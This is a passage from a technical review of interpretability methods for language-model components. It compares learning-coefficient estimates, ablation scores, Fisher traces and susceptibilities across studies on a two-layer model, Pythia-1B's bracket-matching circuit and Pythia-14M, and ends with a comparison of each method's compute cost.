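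This is a good reason not to treat every movement of an LLC curve as a sign that a circuit has formed, but it is less of a problem for the clustering of heads. The toy experiment measured the LLC of a whole network and compared training under different settings, whereas Wang and colleagues compared heads within a single run. If drift adds the same amount to every head's coefficient at a given checkpoint, it cancels out of the distance formula above and leaves the clusters unchanged. Drift that affects some heads more than others would not cancel, and could be mistaken for a difference in role.

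Similar caution is needed with small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers, which do have attention heads. With two heads, the whole-model LLC fell as the heads divided the numbers between them. A weaker fall also occurred in a model with one head, where no division of labour was possible, so a fall alone doesn't show that heads have specialised. When the training data contained errors, the two heads settled into opposing roles without any fall in the LLC.

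Barez and colleagues note that researchers have mostly matched changes in the LLC to known events after training was over, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. The change in 0:7 is a partial exception because the curves revealed it first, but that training run had also already finished.

### Follow-up studies

Most of the later work on these heads comes from Timaeus, the research group behind the original comparison, and uses the same model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reuses the labels for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads. It reports its main results for the original run and includes results for the other three runs in an appendix.

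In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication. They also perturbed the weights of one head at a time, but measured the head's susceptibility, meaning how its expected loss over the sampled weights responds to a small change in the data. They recorded each head's response to many individual tokens, then used principal component analysis to look for the main patterns of variation in those responses.

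The strongest pattern was common to all the heads and accounted for 95% of the variation in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. The second strongest separated the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from all the rest in all four training runs. It accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1, so the difference between the types is small compared with what the heads share.

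Baker and colleagues measured each head on many different tokens, so they did not need the heads' histories, unlike Wang and colleagues, who clustered wrLLC curves from many checkpoints. Both results suggest that weight perturbations can distinguish types of head if researchers measure each head under enough different conditions, and that one number per head is not enough.

The susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the change in loss on the same tokens after ablation. They therefore contain information that the ablation scores do not, although a low correlation does not show which measure sorts heads better. Baker and colleagues checked their patterns against the earlier labels instead of labelling the heads afresh. Those labels included the ones for the bracket heads that Wang and colleagues had found by ablation.

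No one seems to have independently repeated the clustering yet. Ji and colleagues credit the wrLLC with separating the roles of heads in small models whose mechanisms were already known. In Pythia-1B, they used interventions to find the components that match brackets, then tested whether the geometry of those components changed along with their effects. They did not try to sort that model's heads by type.

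## Geometry and ablation across the training of Pythia-1B

Wang and colleagues could check learning coefficients against types of head they already knew. Pythia-1B is about 300 times larger than their model, so Ji and colleagues first had to identify which of its components did a particular job. They then tested whether the components with the most tightly constrained weights at the end of training also do the most damage when removed, and whether the two measurements of a component change at the same time during training. Their results come from one model, one training run and one artificial task.

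### The bracket task and its circuit

The task uses strings of nested brackets of up to four types, and tests the model only where the next token is a closing bracket. The correct token closes the most recent bracket still open, so after "( [ ] {" it is "}". A simple procedure always finds it by keeping a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, each closing bracket removes the top one, and the prediction is the partner of the bracket now on top. The procedure determines the contents of the stack at every position, so researchers can check whether the model represents them.

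Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting the correct closing bracket, which was its top prediction at 59.5% of 5,475 scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, the researchers zero-ablated each of the 144 components. Then, starting from an ablated model, they restored components one at a time until the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and a random wrong one reached 80% of its normal value. They assigned roles using attention patterns, path patching and probes, which are linear formulas fitted to read a quantity such as nesting depth from the residual stream. They used no measurements of weight geometry at this stage, so the circuit is an independent standard. It has 26 components, numbered here by layer and head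 from zero.

| Job | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | Layer-0 MLP block, all eight layer-0 heads |
| Update the stack | MLP blocks in layers 1–5, heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 |
| Find the type of bracket needed | Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | Layer-11 MLP block |
| Adjust the final prediction | MLP blocks in layers 13–15 |

The best evidence for these roles comes from removing particular directions from the components' outputs on new strings. Removing the 24 stack-encoding directions from the outputs of the stack-updating components cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The account is incomplete, because the model retained 76% of its logit difference when the researchers kept only the directions they had identified for the token, stack, position and answer.

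Some parts of the circuit lower accuracy. Removing the answer directions from any one of the last three MLP blocks raised it by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. A learning coefficient doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful contributions, so the researchers compared it with the KL divergence that ablation causes, which counts both alike.

### Keeping the weight draws close

Ordinary SGLD chains left the region where Pythia-1B's predictions stay nearly the same, so Ji and colleagues did not use chains for their main measurements over training. For each component, they drew random directions in weight space and moved the weights a chosen distance forwards and backwards along each one. They counted a draw only if the model stayed inside the region at a quarter, half and all of that distance.

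They tested several distances on 33 components, which were those in the circuit plus seven others chosen at random. With shifts of about 2.5% of the typical weight size, all 256 draws stayed inside the region in 99.96% of cases, where a case is one component at one checkpoint. That share fell to 88.5% with shifts of 10% and to 52% with shifts of 20%.

To estimate a learning coefficient from these draws, the researchers weighted each draw in proportion to $e^{-\tau K}$, where $K$ is its KL divergence from the original predictions. This imitates a sampler that visits low-loss settings more often. It works only when the inverse temperature $\tau$ is small, because at large values a few draws would dominate the average. For larger values, they calculated the soft count of constrained directions from the curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They used six checkpoints to choose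 settings and the other 148 for the statistics.

### Agreement at the end of training

The researchers used their Metropolis sampler to estimate each component's learning coefficient at the final checkpoint, then compared the ranking by learning coefficient with the ranking by ablation score. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

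On bracket strings, the rank correlation between the coefficient estimate and the zero-ablation score was 0.64 over all components, 0.51 among the 128 heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLP blocks. Mean ablation also gave 0.64 overall. An MLP block has 16 times as many weights as a head, which may account for some of the overall correlation, so 0.51 is the better figure to use for heads. A correlation of 0.51 typically means that, in a pair of heads, the one with the higher coefficient also has the higher ablation score about two times in three. The figure for MLP blocks is imprecise because there are so few of them, and a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 0.9.

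On natural text containing brackets, the agreement almost disappeared, with a correlation of 0.16 overall and −0.18 among heads. The natural sample has only 177 scored positions, but noise probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because each measure ranked the components fairly similarly on the two kinds of text. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 for the coefficient estimate and 0.67 for zero ablation, and both should have been low if 177 positions were too few for a meaningful ranking.

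A more likely explanation is that, on natural text, both measures mostly reflect something other than bracket matching. The KL divergence covers every possible next token, and much of the uncertainty in natural text is about whether a bracket comes next. For 18 components, the researchers repeated the estimates using only the relative probabilities of the four closing brackets. The median estimate was 68% of its original value on bracket strings but 0.06% on natural text. The model still uses the stack on natural text, since removing the stack directions lowered accuracy there from 83.6% to 58.2%.

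#### Changing the units of the noise

The agreement with ablation also depends on how the noise is scaled. As a control, the researchers replaced the main experiment's proportional noise with noise of the same absolute size in every weight.

| Noise in the weights | Bracket strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to typical weight size | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Same absolute size | 0.86 | 0.56 |

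The control changed both the overall amount of noise and its distribution among the weights. Probably only the distribution mattered, because multiplying all the noise by a constant does not change the order of the Fisher traces. In both experiments, the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did in the same units.

So the lack of agreement on natural text is partly a result of the choice of units. Agreement on bracket strings is strong, at 0.86, but there is no theoretical reason to prefer the units that produce it. A researcher who chose units because they made the geometry match ablation could not count that match as evidence that the two agree.

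### Levels and changes

Each component has a series of geometric measurements and a series of ablation scores over training. Comparing their levels tests whether both are high at the same checkpoints. Unrelated series can easily pass this test, because any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate. *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level* gives an example in which both population and sea level predict the variety of words in texts. When its analysis compared year-to-year changes instead of levels, no correlation with the variety of words exceeded 0.10 for either one.

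Suppose one measure takes the values 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 at five checkpoints and another takes 1, 3, 4, 6, 7. Both rise throughout, so their levels have a rank correlation of 1. Their changes are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 2, 1, which have a rank correlation of −1. Comparing changes tests whether the two measures jump at the same time, but it discards any slow rise they share, even if that rise has a real common cause.

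A partial correlation removes the influence of other variables. For a rank correlation, the researcher converts the measurements to ranks, predicts each series of ranks from the control variables, and correlates what the predictions miss. With a single control $z$, the result is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} .$$

If two measures have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the training step, their partial correlation controlling for the step is $(0.6-0.49)/0.51\approx0.22$. Ji and colleagues controlled for the training step, the intact model's loss and the typical size of the weights. When they compared changes, they also controlled for the changes in these quantities.

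The researchers fitted a probe at each checkpoint to read the distance to the last open bracket, which the model learns to represent during training. The median component's SGLD estimate had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the probe's accuracy. With the controls, the correlation was 0.46 in levels and 0.02 in changes. The estimates therefore rose over the same broad period as the probe's accuracy but did not indicate when it would jump.

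The whole-model SGLD estimate mainly reflected the model's own loss, with a correlation of −0.99. These chains damaged the model so badly that the perturbed loss varied relatively little over training, so the gap between the perturbed and intact losses grew as the intact model improved.

### The Fisher trace and the model-wide trend

The median rank correlation between the Fisher trace and the zero-ablation score was 0.59 in levels, but fell to 0.15 with the controls. In changes, the partial correlation was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of the components. For the 33-component panel, it was 0.55 on both the original strings and a fresh set.

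To test whether this agreement was specific to each component, the researchers then compared changes in each component's geometry with changes in the model-wide median ablation score and in the score of another component chosen at random.

| Measure | Own ablation score | Model-wide median | Another component's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Soft count, $\tau/\gamma=10^6$ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
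| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A component's Fisher trace agreed almost as well with the model-wide median ablation score as with the component's own. When a component's trace jumps, its ablation score tends to jump, but so do the scores of many other components. But some of the agreement is specific to the component, since for 82% of components, the trace agreed better with the component's own ablation score than with that of a typical other component.

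The traces of different components rise and fall together, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs, compared with 0.47 for the ablation scores. To find out why a component's trace changes, the researchers built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints. They took the component's own weights, the earlier layers and the rest of the model each from one checkpoint or the other. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change in its trace, the earlier layers for 35% and the rest of the model for 44%. In about half the cases, the component's own weights pushed the trace in the opposite direction to its overall change. A rising trace is therefore weak evidence that the component itself has changed.

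Even the direction of the trend depends on the units. When weight shifts were measured relative to the final checkpoint's weights, half the Fisher trace of head 0:0 fell from 0.167 at the start of training to 0.026 at step 8,000, then rose to 0.054 by the end. When they were measured relative to each checkpoint's own weights, it began at 0.010 and ended at 0.054. The weights grew during training, so a shift of fixed size was much larger relative to the early weights than to the final ones. Ji and colleagues chose the final checkpoint's weights as the unit so that a given shift would mean the same change in the weights at every checkpoint.

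### The soft count and the circuit

The large-temperature count, the soft count at $\tau/\gamma=10^6$, is closer to a true learning coefficient than the Fisher trace is. Its changes had a partial correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation score but only 0.13 with the model-wide median. These correlations also control for the Fisher trace, so they measure the information the count adds beyond the trace.

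The count's correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. The gap also appears among heads alone and among MLP blocks alone, so it is not due to a difference between the two kinds of component. The Fisher trace's correlation was 0.56 inside the circuit and 0.49 outside.

Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrain. This raises the trace but adds few directions to the count. The $5+x$ head behaved this way when the rest of the model came to rely on it more. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing correlations. Tracking individual directions from one checkpoint to the next would test it more directly.

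The circuit label may also fit the earlier checkpoints poorly. On strings with two types of bracket, removing head 7:4 lowered the logit difference by 0.28 at step 1,000 but raised it by 0.24 at step 32,000. Head 7:2 contributed almost nothing at step 1,000 and 0.22 at the end of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports similar turnover among induction heads in Pythia-1B and two other models of about the same size. Of the heads that were in the induction circuit when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times.

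This turnover does not affect the correlations over all 144 components, because the researchers measured every ablation score again at each checkpoint. It does affect the comparison between 0.09 and 0.47, which treats the same 26 components as the circuit throughout training. If the difference remains when the circuit is identified separately at each stage, then the count responds least in the components that matter most, and it will be a poor way to detect that a circuit is growing stronger.

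### Why the gain Fisher agrees so well

The partial correlation between the gain Fisher and the zero-ablation score was 0.98 in levels and 0.97 in changes. This is little evidence about the geometry of the weights in general, because the gain Fisher is nearly an ablation itself. It is measured with a step of 0.25% along the line that zero ablation follows all the way to zero. If the KL divergence stayed quadratic along that line, the correlation would be 1.

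The result shows that researchers can usually predict which components will become more or less important under zero ablation by measuring the effect of a very small step towards it. The predictions are less accurate inside the circuit, where the correlations are 0.87 for levels and 0.80 for changes. Self-repair could explain some of this drop in accuracy if later components respond differently to complete removal than to a small reduction.

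Controlling for the gain Fisher reduced the correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in the ablation score from 0.51 to 0.07. This drop is only weak evidence against the trace, because the gain Fisher is nearly a copy of the ablation score, and controlling for it leaves little for any other measure to explain. Mean ablation would be a harder test of the gain Fisher, because it moves a component's output in a different direction.

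### The layer-0 heads as a group

Zero-ablating the eight heads in layer 0 one at a time has little effect for much of training, but ablating them together has a large effect. The table gives the resulting fall in the logit difference, which was about 3.55 in the intact model at both step 32,000 and the end of training.

| Training step | All eight heads together | Sum of eight single ablations |
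|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the layer-0 heads would have seemed hardly to matter if tested one at a time. By the end of training, the heads' individual scores added up to most of their joint effect, although the model's logit difference was about the same as at step 32,000.

The heads need not all carry the same information about the string, even though their joint effect looks like redundancy. In a separate test at the end of training, zero-ablating the group lowered the logit difference by 1.78 on bracket strings, while per-position mean ablation lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the group's output on these strings therefore depends on position, not on the particular brackets. The later layers may work adequately without one head's share of that output but not without all eight. On natural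 text, zero ablation lowered the logit difference by 2.28 and mean ablation by 1.69, so the heads' response to the particular text mattered more.

Ji and colleagues added up the Fisher traces of the eight heads and compared the total with the ablation results over training. Changes in the total had a partial correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed single-ablation scores and 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. They had predicted this because the Fisher traces and the single ablations both measure one head at a time, so they should agree.

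The contrast between 0.71 and 0.03 is exaggerated, however, because the 0.71 is based on KL divergence and the 0.03 on logit difference, which are different measures of damage. When the single ablations are also scored by logit difference, their correlation with the summed traces is 0.22 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). The interval for the joint effect is −0.15 to 0.20. The difference is still in the predicted direction, but the intervals overlap.

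Summed traces cannot detect redundancy, even in principle, because the trace of a group always equals the sum of its members' traces, whether or not their effects overlap. In the earlier example, two heads each write 1 and later components use only the total. Each head alone has a curvature of 1, and the pair has a single curved direction with a curvature of 2, so the pair's trace and the sum of the separate traces are both 2.

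The soft count responds to the overlap only when $\tau/\gamma$ is large enough. For this pair, the joint and summed counts are 0.0098 and 0.0099 when $\tau/\gamma=0.01$, but 0.50 and 0.99 when $\tau/\gamma=100$.

In Pythia-1B at the final checkpoint, the Metropolis estimate for the whole group on bracket strings was 3.90, 5.8% below the sum of the eight separate estimates, 4.14. The gap is more than five times a cautious bound on the sampling error, so the overlap is real. The small gap does not show that the heads are nearly independent, because at these settings the estimate is almost proportional to the trace. On natural text, the joint and summed estimates differed by less than 1%, which is within the error.

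### Pairs of components

A last experiment tested whether geometry can predict when removing two components does more or less damage than the two separate ablations suggest. The Fisher matrix cannot reveal every such interaction, as a small example from Ji and colleagues shows. A model chooses among eight tokens, each labelled by three signs, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and gives each token the logit

$$a x+b y+\kappa\,ab\,z .$$

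Here $a$ and $b$ are changes in the scale of two components' outputs, so 0 means normal and −1 means removed. The number $\kappa$ sets how strongly a change in one component alters the effect of the other. The KL divergence from removing both components exceeds the sum of the divergences from removing each alone by $\log\cosh\kappa$, which is 0 when $\kappa=0$ and about 0.43 when $\kappa=1$. But the curvatures at the normal setting are the same for every value of $\kappa$.

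The researchers therefore measured an interaction curvature, which is $\kappa^2$ in the example. It is the squared size of the response that appears only when both outputs change and that neither component's own effect can reproduce. They estimated it by changing the outputs by 5% or less, which is small enough to preserve the model's predictions. They then compared it with the non-additive part of the effect of zero-ablating both components together, after subtracting what would occur if the logits responded linearly.

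The study tracked 43 pairs of components from the circuit and 43 control pairs matched for component type and distance between layers. On three new sets of strings, the median partial correlation over training was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 for the circuit pairs and about 0.05 for the controls. For changes between checkpoints, the correlation for the circuit pairs was only 0.08 to 0.10.

The association is repeatable, and it persists when all pairs containing any one component are removed. But a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the adjusted ranks, far too little for a researcher to use in choosing which heads to ablate together. Of the 43 circuit pairs, 28 are pairs of layer-0 heads, so the result may mostly reflect that group.

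## Finding which text a head serves

A head's average ablation score doesn't show whether the head helps a little everywhere or a lot on one kind of text. To find out, a researcher can ablate the head, run the model over a large sample and record the change in loss at every position. For a token $y$ that follows a context $x$, the change is

$$d_H(x,y)=\ell^{\,\text{ablated}}_{xy}-\ell^{\,\text{intact}}_{xy}=\log\frac{p^{\,\text{intact}}(y\mid x)}{p^{\,\text{ablated}}(y\mid x)} .$$

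A token whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1 scores 2.08, and a token that becomes more likely scores below zero. The researcher then sorts the positions by score and reads the contexts at the top of the list.

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head in their two-layer model, and the resulting lists of text often described a head's role more specifically than its label did. Among the multigram heads, 1:0 mattered most for prices, hyphenated phrases such as "first-ever" and lengths of time before "ago". Head 1:4 mattered for phrases from news reports, such as "Associated Press", and 0:0 for prepositional phrases such as "plenty of room". Although 0:0 had lost its early role of predicting "ago" after a length of time, it still helped predict "ago" at the end of words such as "Santiago".

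The top of such a list can be unrepresentative. Each list held 1,000 positions out of roughly 100 million. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 5 at each listed position and by 0.01 everywhere else. The listed positions then account for 5,000 units of added loss and the rest for about a million, so the list shows the head's speciality but leaves out most of its contribution to lowering the loss. To check for this, a researcher can sort all the tokens into categories beforehand, such as punctuation or repeated phrases, and average the change in loss within each category.

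### The coefficient on computer code

The weight-based approach starts from a body of text instead of single tokens. The researcher recomputes a head's learning coefficient using the loss on that text, then compares the result with the head's wrLLC or with the coefficients of other heads.

Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have higher coefficients on code from GitHub because code often repeats names and syntax. They expected lower coefficients for multigram heads that store phrases rarely found in code. The estimates matched both predictions.

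The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical wrLLCs, but the coefficient of 1:6 was clearly higher on code. The researchers therefore predicted that 1:6 would specialise in the kinds of repetition common in code. To check, they ablated each head and read the contexts where predictions worsened most. The contexts for 1:6 had more punctuation and special characters, and looked more syntactic, than those for 1:7.

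This check relies on reading examples. Researchers could strengthen it by counting the punctuation in each head's full list, or by having someone sort the contexts without knowing which head they came from. They could also ablate both heads on code and on ordinary text. If 1:6 specialises in code, the ratio of the score on code to the score on ordinary text should be higher for 1:6 than for 1:7.

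Comparing two heads on the same text is safer than comparing one head on two texts, because the whole model's coefficient also varies with the text. On abstracts of scientific papers, for example, the model's coefficient was highest for mathematics, followed by computer science, physics and economics. A head's higher coefficient on a new kind of text may reflect a change across the whole model. This does not affect the comparison between heads 1:6 and 1:7.

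Text can be chosen for the patterns it contains rather than its subject. To isolate simple phrases, Wang and colleagues used a one-layer transformer as the source of the data, because such a model can predict simple multigrams but little else. The coefficients on this data were similar to the ordinary wrLLCs early in training, then fell relative to them. The fall was especially large in the layer-0 multigram heads, which led the researchers to suspect that head 0:7 had changed roles.

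### Susceptibilities

Recomputing the coefficient requires new sampling for every kind of text. Baker and colleagues avoid this by asking how a head would respond to a very small change in the data. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution $q$ is replaced by text from another distribution $q'$:

$$q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,q'.$$

Let $\phi_H$ be the excess loss on the original data when only the weights of head $H$ move, and let $L'$ be the loss on the new text. With inverse temperature $\tau=n\beta$, the susceptibility is

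$$\chi_H=\frac1\tau\,\frac{d}{d\alpha}\big\langle\phi_H\big\rangle_\alpha\Big|_{\alpha=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_H,\;L'-L\big),$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over sampled weights. The second equality holds because the sampler draws weights with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau(L+\alpha(L'-L))}$, apart from the localization term. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ brings down a factor of $-\tau(L'-L)$, and the change in the normalising constant supplies the product of averages that turns the result into a covariance. The covariance uses draws from the original distribution, so the same draws serve for any new text.

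Replacing the new text with a single token in context gives the per-token susceptibility:

$$\chi_H(x,y)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_H,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big).$$

In theory, averaging a head's per-token susceptibility over a dataset gives its susceptibility for that dataset. Baker and colleagues checked this across all heads and datasets and found a correlation of 0.958 between the two. The fitted line had a slope of 9.79, close to the expected 10.

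They also describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the head's learning coefficient. This is only loosely true, because the susceptibility still measures the original loss when the data mixture changes, while the coefficient measures the loss on the new mixture. For example, one weight with curvature 10, $\tau=30$ and a localization strength of 200 has a soft count of 0.300. If the new mixture raises the curvature to 11, the soft count rises to 0.311 when measured with the new loss. It falls to 0.283 when measured with the original loss, because the sampled weights now stay closer to their trained values. Text that is more sensitive to a head can therefore raise the head's coefficient and still give a negative susceptibility.

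#### Reading the sign

A negative susceptibility means that weight changes that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, relative to other tokens. Baker and colleagues call this "expression", meaning that the head helps to predict the token. They call a positive value "suppression", meaning that the head hinders its prediction.

Suppose we draw a head's weights only twice. The trained model's overall loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.1 with the first draw and 2.3 with the second, so $\phi_H$ is 0.1 and 0.3 respectively.

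| Token | Loss in first draw | Loss in second draw | $\chi_H$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sat", which repeats an earlier phrase | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.02 | Expression |
| "ran", in the same place | 4.0 | 3.8 | +0.02 | Suppression |
| A token that follows the overall loss | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | Neither |
| A token the head does not affect | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.01 | Suppression |

For "sat", $\ell_{xy}-L$ is −1.6 in the first draw and −1.2 in the second. It rises with $\phi_H$, so the covariance is 0.02 and the susceptibility is −0.02. The last row shows that the sign is relative. The head has no effect on the token in that row, but the susceptibility is positive because the loss on other tokens rose. A positive value may therefore simply mean that the head helps with this token less than average.

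The practical estimate complicates the sign further. Baker and colleagues average $\phi_H$ over draws in which only the head's weights move, but they average $\ell_{xy}-L$ separately over draws in which the whole model moves. The result is

$$\hat\chi_H=-\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{head}}\big(\phi_H,\ell_{xy}-L\big)+\langle\phi_H\rangle_{\text{head}}\Big(\langle\ell_{xy}-L\rangle_{\text{model}}-\langle\ell_{xy}-L\rangle_{\text{head}}\Big).$$

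In the example, $\ell_{xy}-L$ for "sat" averages −1.4 over the head's draws. If it averages −1.0 over the whole-model draws, the second term is $0.2\times0.4=0.08$, and the estimate changes from −0.02 to +0.06. The head would then appear to suppress a token it helps predict.

Baker and colleagues also compared the sign with the head's output weights, which show directly which tokens' logits the head can raise or lower, and found no simple relation. This is only weak evidence against their interpretation, because they averaged the weights over all the head's internal dimensions, including those inactive in the context.

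### What the responses have in common

Baker and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on each layer separately, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. Each component pairs a pattern across tokens with a pattern across heads.

The first component, common to all the heads, accounts for 95.3% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 1. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated phrases tend to have positive values, while word beginnings and spaces tend to have negative ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

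The second term of the estimate could also produce some of this shared pattern, because the whole-model average is the same for every head. The context almost determines many of the tokens with high positive values, such as the last part of "wavelength". Noise in the whole model could easily harm these predictions more than most, which would raise the estimate in every head. But the researchers found very little correlation between susceptibilities and ordinary token loss, so predictability alone cannot explain the pattern. Taking both averages over the same head's draws would show how much the second term contributes.

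The second component separates the induction circuit (the previous-token, current-token and induction heads) from the other heads. Tokens in repeated phrases are at one end of the component and word endings are at the other. A pair of tokens counted as repeated only if it recurred in the text and was not a common pair, so the component is not just picking out familiar phrases. Relative to the pattern that all heads share, the circuit expresses repeated phrases and the other heads suppress them.

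The third component is less clear, but it involves closing brackets in both layers. It has positive weights on five heads, including the three bracket heads.

*Embryology of a Language Model* followed the responses through training, combining both layers in one table. The first component's share fell from 98.8% at step 900 to 95.2% at the end, as the heads' responses became more varied. The study also found that the model distinguishes spaces by how many other spaces come before them. No small group of heads seemed responsible for this ability, so there may be no useful answer to the question of which head serves long runs of spaces.

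#### One token in different contexts

A head can respond in opposite ways to the same token. On scientific papers, head 0:0 had positive susceptibilities for "to" as an ordinary word and negative ones for "to" inside typesetting commands. On posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, head 1:7 had positive susceptibilities for a slash in a web address and negative ones for a slash between alternatives, as in "saving/committing".

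Single tokens can also explain why a head responds strongly to a whole dataset. The previous-token head 0:1 had an unusually negative susceptibility for code. Baker and colleagues compared it with 0:0 and found that the space token, which made up about a quarter of the sample, accounted for about a third of the difference in their negative responses. The response of 0:1 to code may therefore partly be a response to spaces. The higher coefficient of 1:6 on code could have a similarly narrow cause, which per-token measurements would help to find.

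### Comparing susceptibility with ablation

Baker and colleagues describe the correlations between per-token susceptibilities and zero-ablation scores as very small, based on two heads (0:0 and 1:2) and two kinds of text (GitHub code and mathematics problems). They also found that repeated phrases in a legal text stood out in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in its ablation scores.

The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the variation in susceptibility is common to all heads. If this common part were unrelated to ablation and the rest matched the ablation scores perfectly, the correlation would still be only $\sqrt{0.047}\approx0.22$ in layer 0 and $\sqrt{0.009}\approx0.09$ in layer 1. The legal example has a similar problem, since repeated phrases tend to have positive susceptibilities in most heads. Removing the first component before comparing the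 two measures would be a fairer test.

Sampling noise could also lower the correlation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the susceptibility framework does not address whether a response is reproducible. Researchers could measure this noise by estimating every susceptibility twice with independent chains. If the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.25, noise alone would limit the correlation with ablation to 0.5, even if the true values were perfectly correlated. The principal components barely changed when Baker and colleagues drew new samples of tokens, but this does not rule out noise in individual values, because that noise can average out over thousands of tokens.

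The measures would probably differ even without noise, because they capture different effects. Zero ablation measures how much one token's loss changes when the head's output is removed. Susceptibility measures whether small changes to the head's weights that hurt the model overall also hurt its prediction of that token more than its predictions of others. Researchers could test whether the size of the change explains the difference by reducing the head's output by 1% instead of removing it. They could also compare the measures with a rank correlation, because a few tokens with very large changes in loss can dominate an ordinary correlation.

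A low correlation cannot show that the extra information is useful, so Wang and Murfet tested whether the susceptibilities could predict something else by retraining the two-layer model with different weights on its training tokens. The induction circuit formed earlier when they gave more weight to the tokens that the second component links to it, and formed later or not at all when they gave those tokens less weight. This is good evidence that the component identifies text that is important for the circuit.

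This result does not show that ablation would have chosen worse text. Many of the selected tokens belong to repeated phrases, and almost any method that found such phrases might have the same effect. Researchers could test this by giving the same total extra weight to the tokens most harmed by ablating heads 1:6 and 1:7. If the susceptibility-based choice still changed the circuit's timing more, susceptibilities would contain useful information that the ablation ranking lacks.

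In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested susceptibilities on systems whose internal workings they knew exactly. They studied 38,019 simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. All the machines gave the same answers on a set of test strings, but some kept accepted and rejected strings on separate internal paths and others did not. The estimated susceptibilities distinguished the two groups, so they can reveal differences in mechanism that outputs do not, at least in small systems without attention heads. Ablation can also reveal internal differences, so this result does not show that susceptibilities work better than ablation.

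### Larger language models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. They measured how every head responded to 780,000 tokens, each in its context, then removed the common pattern and grouped tokens with similar responses. Most of the 510 resulting clusters had a recognisable theme.

The clusters often reflected a token's function. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used to mark italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. About half the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method that breaks a model's activations into many rarely active parts. When Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens' responses in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens in the same cluster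 still had similar responses.

These results describe groups of text more than they describe heads. Two tokens share a cluster because their responses are similar across all the heads, and a cluster's label does not show which heads respond most. Averaging each head's responses within a cluster would show how strongly that head responds to it. Researchers could then ablate the heads with the strongest responses and check whether the loss rises more on that cluster than on others.

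## What each method costs to run

Ablating every head in turn takes one run of the model per head, so the number of runs is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. Kadem and Zheng give the example of BERT, which has 144 heads. One more run gives the unmodified loss, and another collects the means or donor outputs used as substitutes.

Estimating a wrLLC takes far more computation than an ablation because the sampler has to update the head's weights many times. Wang and colleagues used four chains of 200 draws, which requires 800 gradient steps per head. The computation for both methods can be measured in text passes, where one text pass is a forward pass over one text. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so a gradient step is equivalent to three text passes for each text in its batch. The comparison here assumes that the ablations use 1,000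 texts and the sampler uses batches of 64, the size Baker and colleagues chose for similar settings.

| | Two-layer model, 16 heads | Pythia-1B, 128 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation: runs over the 1,000 texts | 18 | 130 |
| Ablation: text passes | 18,000 | 130,000 |
| wrLLC: gradient steps | 12,800 | 102,400 |
| wrLLC: text passes | 2.5 million | 19.7 million |

On these assumptions, the wrLLCs take about 140 times as much compute as the ablations in the small model and 150 times as much in Pythia-1B. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token. With texts of 1,024 tokens, a GPU sustaining $10^{14}$ operations a second would finish the Pythia-1B ablations in about 45 minutes and the wrLLCs in about 112 hours.

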